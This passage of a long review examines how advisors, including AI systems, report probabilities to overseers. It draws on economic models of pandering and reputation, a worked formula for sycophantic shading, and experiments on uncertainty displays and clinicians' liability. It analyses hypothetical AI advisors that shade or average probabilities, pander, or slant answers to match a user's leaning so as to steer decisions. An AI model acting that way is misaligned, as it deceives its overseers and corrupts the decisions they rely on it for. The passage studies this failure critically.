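The bias toward agreement should also fade when the truth comes out quickly. As evidence, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the football picks of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000 with the betting line. They found no overall favoritism toward the two New York teams, although local readers would presumably have enjoyed some. They also cite a study finding that financial analysts' forecasts are more optimistic for companies with volatile earnings, where a bad forecast is harder to detect. That study, however, attributed the optimism to analysts keeping managers friendly to get information. The evidence is therefore consistent with the model but doesn't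 rule out other explanations.

### Recommending what the overseer will accept

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an advisor who agrees with the overseer about which of two projects is better. They disagree only about rejecting both, which has value for the overseer but not for the advisor. For example, the overseer may be a commander who already favors a strike, and the two projects may be alternatives to it.

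In their example, one project is a gamble worth either 1 or 7, and the other is a steadier project worth either 4 or 6, with each project's two values equally likely. The overseer knows these odds, but only the advisor knows the actual values. Suppose the advisor always recommends the better project. If the advisor recommends the gamble, it must be worth 7, but if the advisor recommends the steadier project, it is worth 5 on average. An overseer whose favored option is worth 5.2 will therefore accept the gamble and refuse the steadier project.

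The advisor responds by pandering, recommending the gamble a third of the time when it is worth 1 and the steadier project is worth 4. This raises the average value of the steadier project, when recommended, to 5.2, and the overseer accepts that recommendation a quarter of the time. The overseer's average result is 5.75, compared with 6 from always following honest advice. If the favored option is worth more than 5.5, the overseer ignores the advisor. The advisor panders toward the gamble even though it has the lower average value (4 against 5), because the overseer's acceptance depends on how good a project looks once the advisor has recommended it.

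The overseer could get the full 6 by letting the advisor decide, but with an AI advisor that would mean giving up oversight. The overseer does better by promising in advance to accept the gamble every time and the steadier project a quarter of the time. The advisor then has no need to pander, and the overseer gets about 6.1. In the general model, though, some pandering usually remains even under the best promise.

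### A small pressure to agree

A simple model, invented here for illustration, gives the drift a size without any strategic reasoning. The advisor believes the probability is p, the overseer leans toward m, and the advisor picks the report r that minimizes

(r − p)² + λ(r − m)²

The first term is the part of the Brier penalty that the advisor can control, and λ is the weight on agreement relative to accuracy. The best report is a weighted average of the belief and the leaning:

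r = (p + λm) / (1 + λ)

With a belief of 10%, a leaning of 60% and λ = 0.5, the report is about 27%, just over the institution's 25% threshold in the earlier example. A λ of 0.43 is enough to reach that threshold, or 0.14 if the belief is 20%.

The overseer in that example would also have acted on an honest report of 10%, but a report of 27% makes the action easier to defend. The belief p should already account for any evidence the overseer's view provides, so the λ term represents only sycophancy.

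In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik divides most theories of direct communication into those where advisors can withhold evidence but not lie and those, like Crawford and Sobel's, where advisors can send any message without penalty. The illustration falls between the two, because the advisor can misreport the belief but is penalized for doing so. An overseer who knew λ could infer the advisor's belief of 10% from the reported 27%. A court reading the file later could not, because it would know neither λ nor the overseer's leaning.

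### When acting hides the answer

Grading for accuracy requires outcomes, and some are missing because of selective labels, the problem that hides mistaken detentions in bail courts. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) adds that the defendants whose outcomes a court does see aren't a random sample. The judge may have released those who seemed trustworthy in ways the file doesn't record, so their behavior is a poor guide to what the detained defendants would have done.

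Suppose acting on a threat hides whether it was real, and the overseer follows the 25% rule. If the advisor honestly reports 10%, the overseer holds back, the outcome becomes known, and the advisor's expected Brier penalty is 0.09. If the advisor reports 27%, the overseer acts and the forecast can't be scored. The advisor can therefore avoid the penalty by overstating the probability, but not by understating it, because the overseer would still hold back and learn the outcome.

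An overseer who is more eager to act makes this worse. With a 5% threshold, the overseer acts on every report above 5%, so outcomes can be observed only for reports below that. Nobody can check the advisor's calibration between 5% and 25%, the range in which the overseer and the institution disagree.

One-sided feedback can be worse than none. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the truth is equally likely to come out whatever the source reports. Suppose instead that the overseer in the reputation example acts on "real" and learns the truth only after "not real". When an ordinary advisor's evidence points to "not real", it is wrong 37% of the time, and each such error would expose the advisor as ordinary. If the overseer expects honesty, the advisor's average reputation (the overseer's estimate of the chance that the advisor is excellent) is 35% after reporting "not real" and 53% after reporting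 "real". With no feedback, the figures were 44% and 53%, so the temptation to agree was smaller.

The problem is reversed when acting reveals the answer. A doctor who orders a test finds out whether the patient has the disease, but may never find out without it.

### What brings honest advice back

In these models, later verification encourages honest reporting if it doesn't depend on the overseer's decision. In the reputation example, if the advisor's payoff rises in proportion to reputation, honest reporting becomes the advisor's best policy once the overseer learns the truth in about 38% of cases, chosen at random. Where acting destroys the evidence, the overseer would have to hold back in some cases where they wanted to act, which is hard to defend if a miss could kill someone. Random verification is easier where someone can investigate afterwards.

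A second advisor can provide some of this checking. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that bias falls as more independent news outlets can expose a false report. But if one owner controls all the outlets and they share the same quality, the others always confirm the first outlet's report, so adding more changes nothing. Two copies of the same AI model, or two products from one developer, may be closer to this case than to real competition. Paying advisors to agree with each other doesn't help either, because each then has a reason to guess what the others will report.

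A second source of advice can also make the first advisor less straightforward. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a decision-maker who averages their own estimate with an advisor's and sometimes also consults a personal AI assistant. The advisor can predict the assistant's answer but doesn't know whether the decision-maker will ask for it, and does best by exaggerating in the opposite direction from that answer.

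Suppose the advisor expects 100 emergency calls in a town, while the decision-maker and the assistant both expect 120. The decision-maker gives equal weight to their own estimate and the advisor's. Half the time, they also consult the assistant and give its estimate twice the weight of each of the others. By Liu and Sinchaisri's formula, the advisor should recommend 72. The decision-maker then settles on 96 without the assistant or 108 with it. An honest recommendation of 100 would lead to 110 or 115 instead.

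This is shading again, and it works only because the decision-maker takes the 72 at face value. In an online forecasting game with 69 participants, a cruder correction of this kind produced a smaller average error than unadjusted advice but didn't eliminate the error. Participants who saw advice from both AI sources still gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. An assistant that merely repeats its user's leaning would make matters worse, because the average would count the same opinion twice.

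Hiding the overseer's leaning is easier than finding a second advisor, and in Prendergast's setting it removes the reason to guess. But the advisor may still know what people in that job usually think. An advisor who doesn't know m will use its average in the formula with λ, so if overseers in that job lean toward 60% on average, the report is still 27%.

An audience with mixed views can also encourage honest reporting. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a source whose readers lean equally in both directions reports honestly, because slanting would lose as much reputation with one half as it gained with the other. But each side may instead choose a source slanted its way. An AI system that can tell from a conversation which way the user leans could slant its answers to suit each side.

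### From paid advisors to trained systems

The advisors in these economic models work out how an overseer will respond, whereas training a language model on ratings strengthens whatever earned high ratings before. None of the economic models was designed to describe that kind of training.

Prendergast's argument applies most easily to systems trained on human ratings. Raters who can't check an answer may compare it with their own view, which the wording of a question often reveals. Training can then favor agreement even if the system has no representation of why it agrees. This can happen even if the raters don't enjoy flattery, since Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that it is reasonable to suspect an answer that contradicts a well-founded belief.

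But one safeguard in the reputation model may be missing from training. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers know that ordinary sources slant their reports. If every ordinary source always agreed with them, readers would treat disagreement as proof of quality, and this limits the bias to 21% in the example. Raters who never correct for slant would not limit the bias in this way.

The advisor in Che and colleagues' model compares projects by multiplying each one's value by the chance that the overseer will accept it. A system rewarded only for the results of accepted suggestions would tend to learn the same comparison by averaging over many cases, so it could pander without foresight.

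Language models that developers haven't trained on the game seem less likely to produce Crawford and Sobel's intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that eight such models mostly reported the true number plus their own bias, which a reader can learn to subtract. They also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which reinforcement-learning agents trained on the game tended to become less informative as the disagreement grew. So rewards can produce something like the predicted loss of information without anyone programming the agents to be vague.

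Economic models also tie the advisor's behavior to the overseer who rewards it. But a developer may train one AI system on ratings from thousands of people, few of whom had reason to fear an inquiry. An overseer who does fear one may therefore be dealing with a tendency to agree that the system learned from other people on low-stakes questions. Changing that overseer's incentives might improve their decisions, but it wouldn't remove the system's tendency to agree.

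## Experiments on how displayed uncertainty changes decisions

In the economic models, an overseer who hears "10%" compares it with a threshold and acts or holds back. Psychologists and economists have tested what people really do by showing them the same forecast in different forms and recording their decisions. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers.

In these experiments, a display can make people trust a forecast more without making their answers more accurate. People can also make fewer mistakes but lose more, if their mistakes are the expensive kind. Only experiments in which one error costs more than the other can show this, so they are the best guide to how an overseer under pressure to act would decide.

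### Numbers against a bare forecast

Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) used a game about icy roads that builds on the one in Roulston, Bolton and colleagues' *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes the 2012 game in full. Each player ran a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money. Leaving them unsalted cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise. The action threshold was therefore a 1/6 chance of freezing, or about 17%. Players earned a real dollar for every $1,000 of play money they had left above $24,000.

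Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, such as 35°F, and one group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency (20 out of 100 days like this). A fourth group instead saw advice from a computer aid that applied the 17% rule correctly. The temperature forecasts were about twice as far off in one half of the game as in the other. These are the results for the 150 players who had the more accurate half first:

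| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost per night | Salted when it wasn't worthwhile | Failed to salt when it was worthwhile | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.2 |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.8 |

(The extra cost compares players' choices with the best use of the true probabilities, so luck with the weather doesn't affect it. The two error columns cover only nights with a 10–23% chance of freezing.)

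Either kind of number reduced the extra cost by roughly a third and raised trust somewhat. The advice was correct, but it did not reliably lower costs or raise trust compared with showing the temperature alone.

On nights near the threshold, showing the percentage also changed which mistakes people made. Needless salting fell from 30% to 10%, but failures to salt rose from 51% to 65%, probably because a 20% chance of freezing seemed too small to justify the cost of salting. When LeClerc asked players about their strategy, those who described a cutoff gave an average of about 31% if they had seen percentages and 27 days in 100 if they had seen frequencies. Players had to work out for themselves what chance of freezing justified salting, but only two of the 155 who saw numbers mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

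These players leaned toward holding back, whereas the overseer in the worked example leans toward acting. A display that makes small probabilities look small might therefore help that overseer but hurt the road managers. The experiment can't show whether it would, because no player risked facing an inquiry.

Numbers also helped when the forecasts became less accurate. The larger the errors, the more likely a forecast of 34°F is to end in a freeze, but a temperature alone doesn't show this. On nights when salting was worthwhile in both halves of the game, players with numbers salted more often in the less accurate half (72% against 64%), while players without them salted less often (58% against 63%). However, people who began with the less accurate half did no better with numbers than without them. They also trusted the accurate forecasts less when they reached them, so starting with the less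 accurate forecasts seems to have cancelled the benefit of numbers.

The closest test of reporting an honest probability alongside the institution's threshold is a follow-up with 170 players, some of whom saw both the chance of freezing and the computer's advice. Decisions by players who saw both cost $1,034 a night when the chance was given as a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, compared with $1,121 for players who saw only the temperature. LeClerc regards the combination as the best format, but this experiment had no group that saw numbers without advice. An earlier conference summary, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), reported that adding advice to numbers didn't improve decisions further. In another follow-up, with 164 players, explaining the 17% rule to people who saw only the advice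 didn't reduce their costs or raise their trust. So there is good evidence for showing the probability, but little sign that adding a recommendation helps much.

### False alarms and later compliance

If a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, even the best warnings will usually be false alarms. In the accurate half of the road game, the computer aid recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and there was no freeze on 25 of those 42. Players followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether the false alarms were why players gave up on the advice.

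LeClerc's dissertation reports on 354 students who each played 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. The penalty was now $5,000, so the correct threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. Depending on the group, the aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the players with an aid also saw the chance itself.

| Aid recommends salting from | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost per night of always obeying | Players' cost with advice only | Players' cost with advice and probability | Trust (1 to 6) |
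|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 warnings | 2 | $920 | $1,050 | $991 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 warnings | 6 | $963 | $1,033 | $994 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 warnings | 11 | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 | 2.8 |

Players trusted an aid more when it gave fewer false alarms, and they most trusted the one that missed 11 of the 18 freezes and would have cost them the most if they had always followed it. An institution that judged its warning system by users' trust would therefore have chosen the worst one. The players' decisions were better than their trust ratings, since those with the 40% aid ignored enough of its advice to lose less than if they had always followed it.

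Players showed a fairly small cry-wolf effect. They followed aids that warned at a 20% or 30% chance of a freeze more than one that warned at 10%. For players who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% produced no reliable change in cost, trust or compliance. Showing the probability beside the 20% aid's advice had a larger effect than raising its threshold. It reduced the cost by $59 a night and made players more likely to follow the advice, perhaps because a false alarm is easier to forgive if the warning gave only a 25% chance of a freeze.

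False alarms may do more damage outside the laboratory, where people live with the same warning service for years. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares tornadoes in areas of the United States with different records of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. This wasn't an experiment, and the areas may differ in ways the analysis didn't capture. But the result suggests another drawback of an overseer having a very low threshold for acting. If acting means warning other people, each needless warning may make them less likely to respond to the next one.

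### When the forecast contradicts the usual choice

Telling someone honestly that a loss is unlikely is hardest when they normally act to prevent it. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, created a mild version of this situation with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the others, and every 1,000 tokens they kept earned them a dollar. All the students knew that the probability of a loss would average 50% over the game. Some also saw each round's probability, some saw a recommendation based on it, some saw both, and some saw neither.

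When protection costs 25 tokens, the threshold is 25%. A sensible player who knows only the 50% average always pays, so a forecast mainly helps identify the rounds in which paying is a waste. These players resemble an overseer who acts unless given a good reason not to. When protection costs 75 tokens, the threshold is 75%, and a sensible player takes the risk by default.

Players did better with recommendations when the default was right and with probabilities when they needed to abandon it. Bolton and Katok attribute the difference to the cry-wolf effect. A player who is told "take the risk" and then loses 100 tokens thinks the advice was wrong and is less inclined to follow it next time. A loss after a stated probability of 15% is easier to accept as bad luck. Showing both the probability and the recommendation gave most of the benefit of each. As in the road game, explaining how the recommendations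 worked was a poor substitute for giving the probabilities.

This is the most direct evidence for giving an action-prone overseer a number instead of a verdict. An important limit is that these players had good reasons for their default and themselves lost tokens for both kinds of error. They already wanted to lose fewer tokens, and a clear probability helped them do it. An overseer whose private threshold for acting is 5% can understand an honest 10% perfectly and still act.

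### Words, relative risks and pictures

Many advisors use words such as "unlikely" to avoid suggesting more precision than they have. Bolton and Katok point out that readers attach very different probabilities to the same word and that context affects how they read it. They cite work by Weber and Hilton (1990) and Harris and Corner (2011) on the *severity effect*, in which people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more severe.

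The severity effect matters when one error does more harm than the other, because readers then count the harm twice. Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 10% for a brief power cut and 20% for an explosion (the figures are invented). The threshold for acting on an explosion is already lower because an explosion does more harm, so a reader who also thinks it more likely will act on weaker evidence than even a very cautious policy requires. This is a belief distortion, meaning that the reader's probability changes when only the stakes have changed. The advisor may not notice it because the word in the report stays the same. Bolton and Katok describe a 2012 study by Budescu and colleagues, which found that readers are more consistent when a numerical range appears beside the word.

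Numbers can also push people toward action. LeClerc cites an estimate that about 1.25% of smokers get lung cancer, compared with 0.22% of nonsmokers. "Almost six times the risk" accurately describes those figures but sounds much more alarming than "1.25%". Research on health risks suggests that relative figures like this get people to take precautions, sometimes ones that aren't worthwhile. An advisor who wanted to please an action-prone overseer could therefore describe a 10% threat as "five times the usual level" without stating anything false. Giving the absolute probability as well makes this slant easier to spot.

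A *quantile dotplot* shows the range of outcomes in a forecast as a set of equally likely dots, so someone waiting for a bus can count the dots that fall before a given time. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues reported in 2018 that displays of this kind improved people's decisions about public transit. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) write in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* that others have criticized such graphics as too complex, and they tested a much simpler picture.

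Markus and colleagues asked 104 people, about half of them students, to play customer service agents and match emails to prepared replies. An AI ranked eight possible replies to each email, and its first choice was right for eight of the ten emails. One group saw the AI's confidence as decimals and the other saw it as traffic lights. The researchers counted correct matches and did not penalize either kind of mistake. The groups did about equally well on seven of the ten emails and found the work about equally demanding.

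The other three emails gave mixed results. On one, the AI scored its first two replies 0.57 and 0.43, and both got a yellow light. With traffic lights, 45 of 51 people chose correctly, compared with 35 of 53 with decimals. The researchers think that two yellow lights made people decide for themselves, whereas the decimals always showed one reply scoring higher. On another, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, shown as yellow and red. This time 51 of 53 people chose correctly with decimals and 43 of 51 with traffic lights, perhaps because the red light discouraged people from choosing the second reply. These explanations are tentative because the emails differed in difficulty and came in a fixed order, but they point to a weakness of colored categories. Whoever sets the boundary between yellow and red partly decides what the user will do, and the user can't see how close a score was to that boundary.

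### AI advice when both errors cost the same

Most experiments on AI confidence scores count how many answers people get right. Hullman and colleagues explain that this is a poor measure of decision quality when some errors are worse than others. For example, a doctor who orders a melanoma test when psoriasis is the more likely diagnosis will usually be wrong about the disease. The test may still be the right decision, because a missed melanoma is so much worse than an unnecessary test. If both errors count equally, the doctor gets a lower score for ordering it.

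In Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, 201 people recruited online were paid a flat $5 to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. They answered alone, saw an AI's ranked list of labels and answered again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label. Final accuracy was 57% with the probabilities and 52% without them, while confidence and ratings of the AI's trustworthiness hardly differed. In the road game, by contrast, showing numbers raised both trust and the quality of decisions.

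Even with this improvement, people did slightly worse than if they had always accepted the AI's first label, which was right 59% of the time. The effect of the probabilities also depended on how much people knew about plants or animals. Those who knew more became suitably less confident, which suggests that they treated the AI more as a second opinion than as an authority.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, also paid participants a flat $5. Their 445 participants used census, credit and school records to make predictions about people, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw how uncertain it was. Showing the uncertainty improved accuracy more than showing the prediction alone, and it brought people's confidence closer to their performance.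 In a second experiment, several ways of drawing the uncertainty worked about equally well. But the researchers had checked the quality of the uncertainty estimates against the correct answers before showing them to anyone. An AI system in real use can't do that for a new case, so its estimates may be less helpful.

Developers can also show a *prediction set* instead of probabilities. This is a list of possible answers built to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. They choose a cutoff using past cases with known answers, then list every answer that passes it. A doctor might see "melanoma or psoriasis". Hullman and colleagues point out that the list doesn't show which answer is more likely, and that the 90% applies to cases in general rather than to this patient. They consider prediction sets ideal for people who want to protect themselves against the worst case, but say it remains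 unclear how the sets affect decisions compared with other displays.

That makes prediction sets a risky format for an overseer who fears a miss. The question of whether a threat is real has only two possible answers. If the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 5%, the overseer sees "real or not real" for a threat at 10% and for one at 60%. The institution in the worked example, with its 25% threshold, wants different decisions in those two cases, but in both the overseer could truthfully write in the file that the AI had not ruled the threat out.

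### Which AI assessments to disclose

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for the best way to divide work between people and an AI. Participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose probabilities the researchers had calibrated. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities, so false positives and false negatives cost them the same.

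In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers plotted human accuracy at every level of AI confidence. They used this curve to predict how well different disclosure policies would work, then tested five of those policies on another 2,000 people.

| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
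| People decide with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide with one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI's probability clearly helped people who had to judge every statement. But when the AI was fairly confident (below 33% or above 69%), people would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers' model suggests that people overrated their own evidence more than they distrusted the AI. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this did little harm to their accuracy. For GPT-5.6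 Sol, a much newer model, the researchers estimate that the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

How much the AI should disclose depends on the shape of the accuracy curve, which plots how often people are right against the probability they see. The researchers estimated that people are right 73% of the time when they see 24%, 64% when they see 57%, and 79% when they see 81%. Suppose 42 statements have a probability of 24% and 58 have a probability of 81%, for an average of 57%. People should get about 76 of the 100 right if they see the separate figures, but only 64 if they see "57%" every time. Averaging lowers accuracy in this way where the curve is *convex*, which it is along more or less its whole length, so the AI does best to disclose its exact probability whenever a person makes the decision.

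Three rough probabilities worked as well as exact ones in the test, but that result depends on both kinds of error counting equally. The lowest of the three signals, "24%", covered every statement that the AI had put below 40%. With a 50% threshold, "probably false" is the best answer for all of them. An institution with a 25% threshold would want to act at 38% and not at 2%, but it would see "24%" in both cases.

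Agarwal and colleagues note that the curve can track whatever the designer cares about, even if the person deciding wants something else. The overseer in the worked example acts above 5%, so the curve of the institution's losses jumps at that point. The institution expects to lose 0.12 at 4%, where the overseer holds back, and 0.94 at 6%, where the overseer acts. With this jump, full disclosure may no longer be best. In the earlier case with 40 threats at 10% and 60 at 0%, an advisor could report the group average of 4% for all 100. The overseer would then hold back every time, and the institution would lose 12 instead of 36.

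An advisor that reported the 4% would be withholding what it knew about each case in order to steer the overseer. The main objections to shading would therefore still apply, even though the figure would be calibrated and, if labeled as a group average, true. An overseer who found out that the advisor had averaged in 40 threats at 10% would ask to see them separately.

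## Studies of clinicians using AI advice

The players in the weather games lost money for both kinds of mistake, but the personal consequences for doctors are more lopsided. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* points out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a public outcry or a lawsuit, whereas a missed diagnosis can bring both. Tests and treatments meant mainly to protect the doctor from a lawsuit are called *defensive medicine*.

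In *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, 93% of whom said they practiced defensive medicine. Patients sue doctors in these fields unusually often, so the figure is probably lower for doctors in general. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. These surveys show that doctors feel pressure, but they don't measure how many unnecessary tests doctors order.

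### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with an AI

An AI can add to this pressure because a lawyer can later compare its findings with the doctor's. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The jurors' verdicts depended heavily on what they read about the AI:

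| What jurors read about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and its false omission rate was given | 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

(The false omission rate is the share of the AI's "no bleed" results that are wrong.)

Jurors judged a radiologist's mistake more harshly if the AI had been right, even though the mistake was the same every time. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic that never fails, and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts an AI once they know that the AI makes mistakes. If so, overseers can disagree a little more safely with an advisor that gives its error rates.

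An invented example shows how these verdicts could change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose the radiologist loses 1 unit from a needless follow-up scan and 20 from a lost lawsuit, and every miss ends in court. If the AI found nothing, the expected loss from a miss is 10, so a scan seems worthwhile to the radiologist when the probability of a bleed is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI flagged a bleed, the expected loss is 15 and the threshold falls to 1/16, or about 6%. The flag is evidence of a bleed, so it should raise the radiologist's estimate of the probability. But it also lowers the threshold for ordering a scan, and the lower threshold protects only the radiologist.

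How a radiologist uses AI also affects perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 follow-up in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with an AI give radiologists a reason to agree with it, and that patients then face anxiety and extra tests.

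These verdicts are only a rough guide to what happens in court. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, and AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up can't predict real-world outcomes. The follow-up also leaves open whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality.

Jurors don't always punish doctors for rejecting an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. The German physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

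All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation of standard care than to reject it (the Americans' average ratings were 5.45 and 4.74 on a seven-point scale). When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly (5.16 and 5.03 among the Americans). Doctors seem most exposed to liability when they reject AI advice that matches standard care. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning may be in that position, since jurors can easily assume that a careful radiologist would have ordered another scan. But choosing a dose is a different kind of decision from making a diagnosis, and the test for "similar" ratings could have missed a small difference.

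### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

McLaughlin and Spiess's model of *recommendation-dependent preferences* applies to doctors as well as judges. If the doctor and the hospital each lose 1 from a false alarm and 3 from a miss, the doctor should act when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. But if the doctor loses another 5 from a miss that went against the AI's advice, a recommendation to act lowers the doctor's threshold to 1/(1 + 3 + 5), or about 11%. The doctor therefore follows the recommendation too often and makes too little use of what the AI doesn't know, such as how the patient looks.

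McLaughlin and Spiess prove that showing a recommendation can be worse than showing none. In an invented example, a doctor examines 100 patients and thinks each has a 15% chance of a disease. An AI flags 50 of them, whose true chance is 20%. The other 50 have a true chance of 10%. Both figures are below the hospital's 25% threshold for treatment, so the AI shouldn't change any decision. The hospital weights each miss at 3 and each false alarm at 1. Without the AI, the doctor treats nobody and misses 15 cases, for a total of 45. With it, a doctor who fears the extra loss treats all 50 flagged patients, which leads to 40 false alarms and leaves 5 misses among the other patients, for a total of 55.

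McLaughlin and Spiess suggest avoiding some of this harm by having the AI recommend action less often, or give a neutral "don't know" when it has little to contribute. They prove that some policy with a neutral option does at least as well as both the doctor alone and the AI alone, if nobody penalizes the doctor for a mistake after "don't know". In the example, the AI would answer "don't know" for all 100 patients, and the cost would return to 45.

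They also consider an AI that reports a probability. A doctor may still read a high number as a recommendation to act. In one version of their model, the extra loss from a miss is proportional to the reported probability. With a maximum extra loss of 5, a reported 10% adds 0.5 to the loss from a miss, which lowers the threshold from 25% to about 22%. A reported 60% adds 3, which lowers the threshold from 25% to about 14%. If juries and managers respond in the same graded way, an honest probability for an unlikely threat should put much less pressure on the doctor than a flag would. The mock-juror experiments tested flags, so they can't confirm this.

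If numbers do put pressure on doctors, the AI could withhold those in the middle of the range. Unlike with shading, the doctor would know that the number was missing and roughly why. But withholding makes decisions worse in the ordinary case, where doctors have no extra loss to fear. And if the hospital stored the hidden number, a lawyer might be able to obtain it, which would give the doctor reason to fear it again.

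The main field evidence for the model is still Albright's study of Kentucky's bail courts. A comparable hospital study would have to separate the effect of a doctor's fear of blame from the effect of the information in the AI's advice, and the clinical experiments below weren't designed to do that.

### What radiologists do with probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how clinicians combine an AI's probabilities with their own judgment. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, each working under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. For each possible problem, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers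 counted a reading as accurate if it agreed with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

On average, seeing the AI's probabilities didn't make the radiologists more accurate, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the patient's clinical history did. With the AI's probabilities, losses in some cases offset gains in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The probabilities also improved accuracy when the radiologist was unsure and reduced it when the radiologist was confident.

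The radiologists' probabilities moved toward the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. Agarwal and colleagues explain the results by two mistakes. The first is *automation neglect*, giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. By itself, this would only waste part of the AI's value. The second is treating the AI's evidence as independent when the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image. This mistake can leave the radiologist worse off than with no AI.

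A radiologist can make both mistakes at once, giving the AI's report too little weight while also treating it as separate evidence. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises the estimate to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9. The AI also reports 30%, because of the same shadow, so the estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who took the report as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 3.9 again and reach 62%. One who also gave the report only half its proper weight (applied as an exponent, as in Agarwal and colleagues' model) would reach 46%, which is still much too high.

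If an overseer already leans toward acting, even an honest AI advisor that has read the same file may seem to confirm the overseer's suspicion when it is only repeating it. The advisor could reduce this risk by naming the evidence behind its number, so that the overseer can see which parts are new.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to give a case to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's probabilities with their own readings, many more patients would benefit from having their radiologist see those probabilities. The radiologists in the study were reading old cases, so their errors could not harm patients or lead to lawsuits.

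### Under-use and over-reliance

Some experiments suggest that clinicians ignore good advice from AI, and others suggest that they follow bad advice. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Following bad advice is a form of *automation bias*, which means trusting a machine's output too much or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

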